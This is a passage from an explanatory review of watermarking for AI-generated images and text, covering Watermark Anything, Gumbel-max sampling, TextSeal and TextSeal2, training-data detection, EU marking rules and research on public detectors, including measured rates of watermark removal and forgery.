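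Detection was also easier in the experiment than it would often be in practice, because all the training data was watermarked and the researchers had the exact texts and could run the student themselves. A company that suspects a competitor would often have only the competitor's chatbot to query and a huge log of its own answers, few of which the competitor had used. The 2024 results suggest that detection can still work in such cases, but with weaker evidence and only if enough of the training data is watermarked. The teacher was itself built on a Qwen model, so the experiment does not show how well the test works between models with different tokenizers.

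If a properly run test gives a very small p-value, the company has strong evidence that the competitor's model learned from text with its watermark. To show that the competitor took the answers deliberately and against the rules, the company would need other evidence, such as account records and the terms of use. The competitor may instead have bought a dataset without knowing where it came from, collected chatbot answers that users had posted online, or hired workers who used the chatbot to do their tasks. A large p-value would not rule out training on the answers, because the competitor could have paraphrased them first, which can weaken the watermark.

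## Marking images and text so their origin can be checked

Most watermarks let someone check where a particular picture or passage came from, which is a simpler purpose than tracing training data. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) presented an image watermark that still works when only part of a picture carries it, in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2025.

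### Watermark Anything

Earlier image watermarking methods gave one result for the whole picture, and the watermark became harder to detect as the marked area shrank. Someone who pasted an AI-generated figure into a large photograph could therefore accidentally make the mark undetectable. A single result can also be unfair to an artist who used AI only to fill in a corner. Watermark Anything checks each pixel separately, so it can show which parts of a picture carry a mark.

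It consists of two neural networks. The embedder hides a 32-bit message m, which can take about 4.3 billion different values, in a picture x. It computes a faint pattern δ from the picture and the message, then adds it to the pixels:

$$x_m = x + \alpha \, J(x) \odot \delta(x, m).$$

J(x) maps the largest change the eye would miss at each pixel, and this is larger on rough textures than on a clear sky. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and α sets the overall strength.

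The extractor produces 33 numbers for every pixel. One scores whether the pixel carries a mark, and the others each correspond to one bit of the message. A picture counts as marked if more than 7% of its pixels score above the threshold. To read the message, the software averages each bit over the marked pixels. The extractor has 96 million parameters and the embedder 1.1 million, because embedding has to be fast enough to run wherever people create images.

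Sander and colleagues trained the two networks together on 118,000 photographs. At each step, a program removed the mark from random parts of the picture, then cropped, rotated, blurred or compressed the result. The extractor had to find the remaining marked pixels and read the message. The researchers ignored the mark's visibility at first, then added the map J in a second phase, along with pictures containing up to three different messages.

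A picture assembled from several marked sources can contain several messages, and averaging would scramble them. The software therefore reads a separate 32-bit string from each marked pixel and uses a clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, to link pixels whose strings differ by at most one bit. DBSCAN does not require the number of messages in advance. In the experiments, it discarded groups smaller than about 2% of the picture.

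The main test compared Watermark Anything with five earlier methods on 10,000 photographs.

| Change to the picture | Detected | Message bits correct | Best detection by an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Flipping, cropping, rotation, perspective | 99.3% | 91.8% | 62.4% |
| Colour changes, blur, JPEG compression | 100.0% | 99.9% | 90.1% |
| Software repaints part of the picture | 97.9% | 99.2% | 89.4% |
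| Only 10% of the picture is marked | 100.0% | 95.3% | 83.2% |

Detecting the watermark is more reliable than reading its message. After cropping and similar changes, the extractor got about 29 of the 32 bits right on average, which may not be enough to identify the source. The false-positive rate on photographs was 0.04%. Unlike the rate for text watermarks, it was measured rather than calculated from a formula, so it could differ on drawings or medical scans.

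When a picture held five messages, each covering a tenth of it, the software still read more than 95% of the bits after the researchers flipped the picture and changed its contrast. It failed when they also applied JPEG compression, which is a serious weakness for pictures on the web. The software's mark is also sometimes visible as a repeating pattern, for example in animal fur. Some other methods can hide over 100 bits, but their marks do not survive cropping.

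Watermark Anything is now part of Meta Seal, which Meta presents as an open-source suite of watermarking tools for images, video, audio and text. The suite also includes the radioactivity and benchmark tests. On his website, Sander calls himself a core contributor and writes that Watermark Anything and TextSeal "power this release". *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) describes separate work by Meta's engineers on a large-scale video watermarking system that uses ordinary processors because they are more efficient to operate than graphics chips.

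### Gumbel-max sampling

The green-list scheme can make text worse because it changes the model's probabilities. Gumbel-max sampling, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 and developed with Hendrik Kirchner, keeps those probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random numbers used to choose between tokens.

For every candidate token v, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number R_v between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. If the model gives v the probability p_v, the next token is

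$$x = \arg\max_v \; R_v^{1/p_v}.$$

Suppose the model gives "boat" a probability of 60% and "ship" 40% after "the small", and the key produces 0.5 for "boat" and 0.8 for "ship". The rule compares 0.5^(1/0.6), about 0.32, with 0.8^(1/0.4), about 0.57, and picks "ship". Over all keys, it picks "boat" exactly 60% of the time.

To see why, imagine a race in which each token runs a random distance, −ln R_v, at speed p_v. The rule picks the token that finishes first. Because the distances are exponentially distributed, each token's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. The watermark is therefore distortion-free, meaning that, averaged over keys, every token keeps the probability the model gave it.

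A detector with the key recomputes R for each token in a text. The chosen tokens tend to have high values, so the detector adds up

$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - R_t).$$

In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 200 tokens score about 200, give or take 14. The "ship" in the example adds about 1.6. For unmarked text, S follows a gamma distribution exactly, which gives the p-value. As with green lists, predictable text carries little signal.

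The drawback is that the key makes the model's output deterministic, so the same prompt always gets the same answer, and a model that repeats a phrase can get stuck in a loop.

### TextSeal

In the TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues restored variety by using two keys. Before each token, the software chooses a key at random, with a 90% chance of choosing the first by default. The detector can't determine which key produced a token, so it scores the token under both and takes a weighted average. It can also use a small language model to estimate how many words would have fitted at each position, and give more weight to tokens where many would have.

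To test whether readers notice the watermark, the researchers collected 6,000 pairs of answers in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer was marked. Ties made up 79% of pairs, including those on which all three annotators disagreed. The marked answer won 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times. A further statistical test put the overall difference in preference within five percentage points, but the Arabic pairs alone narrowly failed it.

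Average scores on 12 benchmarks also barely changed. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3%, mostly because the model left out a line its code needed. The researchers attribute such differences to chance, since scores varied by similar amounts when the key or random seed changed.

Detection was weaker on short answers. In a test of 6,000 questions in the same five languages, TextSeal detected 63% of answers, which were about 150 tokens long, at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

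A few AI-written paragraphs in a long human-written report have little effect on the report's total score. TextSeal therefore also scores overlapping windows of several sizes, each size double the previous one, and looks for the windows with the strongest scores. A 12,000-token document has roughly 1,000 such windows, compared with about 72 million possible passages. Checking 1,000 windows makes it more likely that one will score high by chance, so the p-value of the best window must be multiplied by about 1,000.

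The researchers placed 400 marked tokens, generated with settings that strengthen the signal, in unmarked Wikipedia text. Scoring the whole document stopped working when it reached around 4,000 tokens, but the window search still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ at 12,000 tokens, when 3.3% of the text was marked. In an 8,000-token document, the search also worked when they split the marked text into three pieces, but did much worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each.

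TextSeal marks text as a model writes it. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Fernandez, Sander and co-authors instead had a language model rewrite existing text with a watermark. This worked well for open-ended prose such as books but poorly for code.

### TextSeal2

Choosing between two keys weakens the signal. If TextSeal uses each key half the time, only one of the two scores for each token carries any signal, so averaging them halves the signal. The noise shrinks only by a factor of √2, because the errors in the two scores are independent. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by the same factor, and the detector needs about twice as much text for the same evidence. At TextSeal's default setting, the loss is only about 9%, but the answers are less varied.

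In the TextSeal2 paper, Sander and colleagues merge the keys instead. They convert each key's number R into a value G on the standard bell curve, then combine the two values and add fresh noise η:

$$G^* = \frac{G^{(1)} + G^{(2)}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \tilde{R} = \Phi\!\left(\rho\, G^* + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta\right).$$

The function Φ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1, which the Gumbel-max rule uses as before. The setting ρ controls variety. At 1 the keys determine everything, and at 0 there is no watermark. The detector can compute G* from the two keys, so it no longer has to average a useful score with a useless one.

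The noise formula comes from AutoMark, a single-key watermark by Thibaud Gloaguen, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev. With ordinary generation, TextSeal2 detects as much as AutoMark. The merging lets a company use several keys without weakening its own detector, so it can publish one of them. At equal variety, TextSeal2 detected 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than TextSeal, depending on the model.

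The larger gain comes under speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. In each round, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the drafts up to some point, then adds one token of its own. Earlier watermarks typically used a separate key for the large model's replacement tokens, which diluted the signal. In the main experiment, the tokens the large model added at the end of each round made up 37% of the text.

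TextSeal2 keeps the same keys by continuing the race after one token wins. The other tokens still have some distance left to run, and because the distances are exponential, what remains follows the same distribution as a fresh start. The software can therefore run one more race over the remaining distances to decide where to stop and which token to add. The text still follows the large model's probabilities exactly.

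The table gives the share of 200-token answers detected at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, with variety held equal. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, and a smaller Qwen model drafted eight tokens at a time. OpenAI developed textGrain.

| Watermark | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain, as reimplemented | 89% | 67% |
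| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |

OpenAI has not published textGrain's code, so Sander and colleagues wrote their own version, and OpenAI's settings may differ. They also measured the 67% detection rate using a general method of speculative decoding that they applied to TextSeal2's competitors. With the procedure OpenAI designed for textGrain, detection rose to 84%, but each round produced 5% fewer tokens. Given the uncertainty, 84% is not clearly different from 89%.

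That slowdown breaks one of the four requirements that Sander and colleagues set for a deployed watermark. The watermark should preserve the model's probabilities, keep answers varied under a fixed key, add very little delay, and let speculative decoding accept as many drafts as before. The requirements do not include resistance to removal. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase watermarked answers, almost every watermark they tested disappeared, including their own. They had expected this because all these watermarks depend on the exact sequence of tokens.

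### The EU marking duty and other companies' watermarks

The EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make their systems' text identifiable by machine. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic and about 190 others signed an EU code of practice on marking that July.

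Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for Gemini, in new Claude models. Like Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text changes only the source of randomness. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. The company acknowledges that the watermark is weaker in code, where a different token could break the program, and in short or lightly edited passages.

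OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Sharma (2026) reports in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that the company planned to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU first. With a 1% false-positive target, OpenAI's detector recognises roughly four in five passages of 200 tokens, according to company figures that Rijo (2026) cites in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. That target is ten times the one in the TextSeal2 experiments, so the results are not directly comparable.

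Meta has released TextSeal's code, but it is less clear whether its own products use the watermark. Milis and colleagues list TextSeal among methods "deployed in production systems", without naming a product. In the TextSeal2 paper, Sander and colleagues write that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI watermark their models' output, but say of TextSeal only that they "released" it. Sander has stated that TextSeal powers Meta Seal, but Meta Seal is a set of tools, so this does not establish that Meta's chatbot watermarks its answers.

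In May, the European Commission (2026) published a study that assesses marking techniques by effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. Current text watermarks do badly on accessibility, which means how easily people can check for a mark and understand the result. Anthropic limits its detector to some business customers and eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI is also starting with researchers, although its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool for checking images and audio. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reports that Aaronson said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public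 detectors.

### Could detection be public?

Companies keep text detectors private mainly because people could use them to remove or forge watermarks. Forgery means adding the watermark to text the company's model did not write, for example to blame the company for a defamatory sentence. Milis and colleagues argue that this risk is limited enough for a company to publish part of its detector. They propose publishing one of TextSeal's two keys and keeping the other secret. Anyone could then run a weaker test, while the company could still run the full one.

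The secret key also helps the company notice tampering. Untouched text should score similarly under both keys. Someone who tampers with the text knowing only the public key mostly changes the public score, so a large gap between the two scores suggests tampering. The company therefore checks for both the watermark and the gap.

The risk depends on how much the public detector reveals. When it returned only yes or no, forgery almost never worked, and removal succeeded against the company's checks about as often as it did without a detector. Milis and colleagues found that detectors showing p-values or scores for individual tokens helped attackers much more.

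Even with no detector available, paraphrasing got past both of the company's checks for 81% of marked texts. With token scores from the public key, the most successful attack got past both checks for 99%, with little extra damage to the text. Milis and colleagues call this improvement slight, but it cut the share of texts on which removal failed from 19% to about 1%. Their conclusion that public detection adds little to removal is better supported for detectors that give only a yes-or-no answer than for those that reveal token scores.

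The effect on forgery was larger, as token scores let attackers fool the public detector on nearly every text they tried. The company's private checks caught most of the simpler forgeries, but 45% got through when attackers avoided a large gap between the scores. A positive result from such a public detector would be weak evidence in a dispute over who wrote a text, and even the company's confirmation would not settle it.
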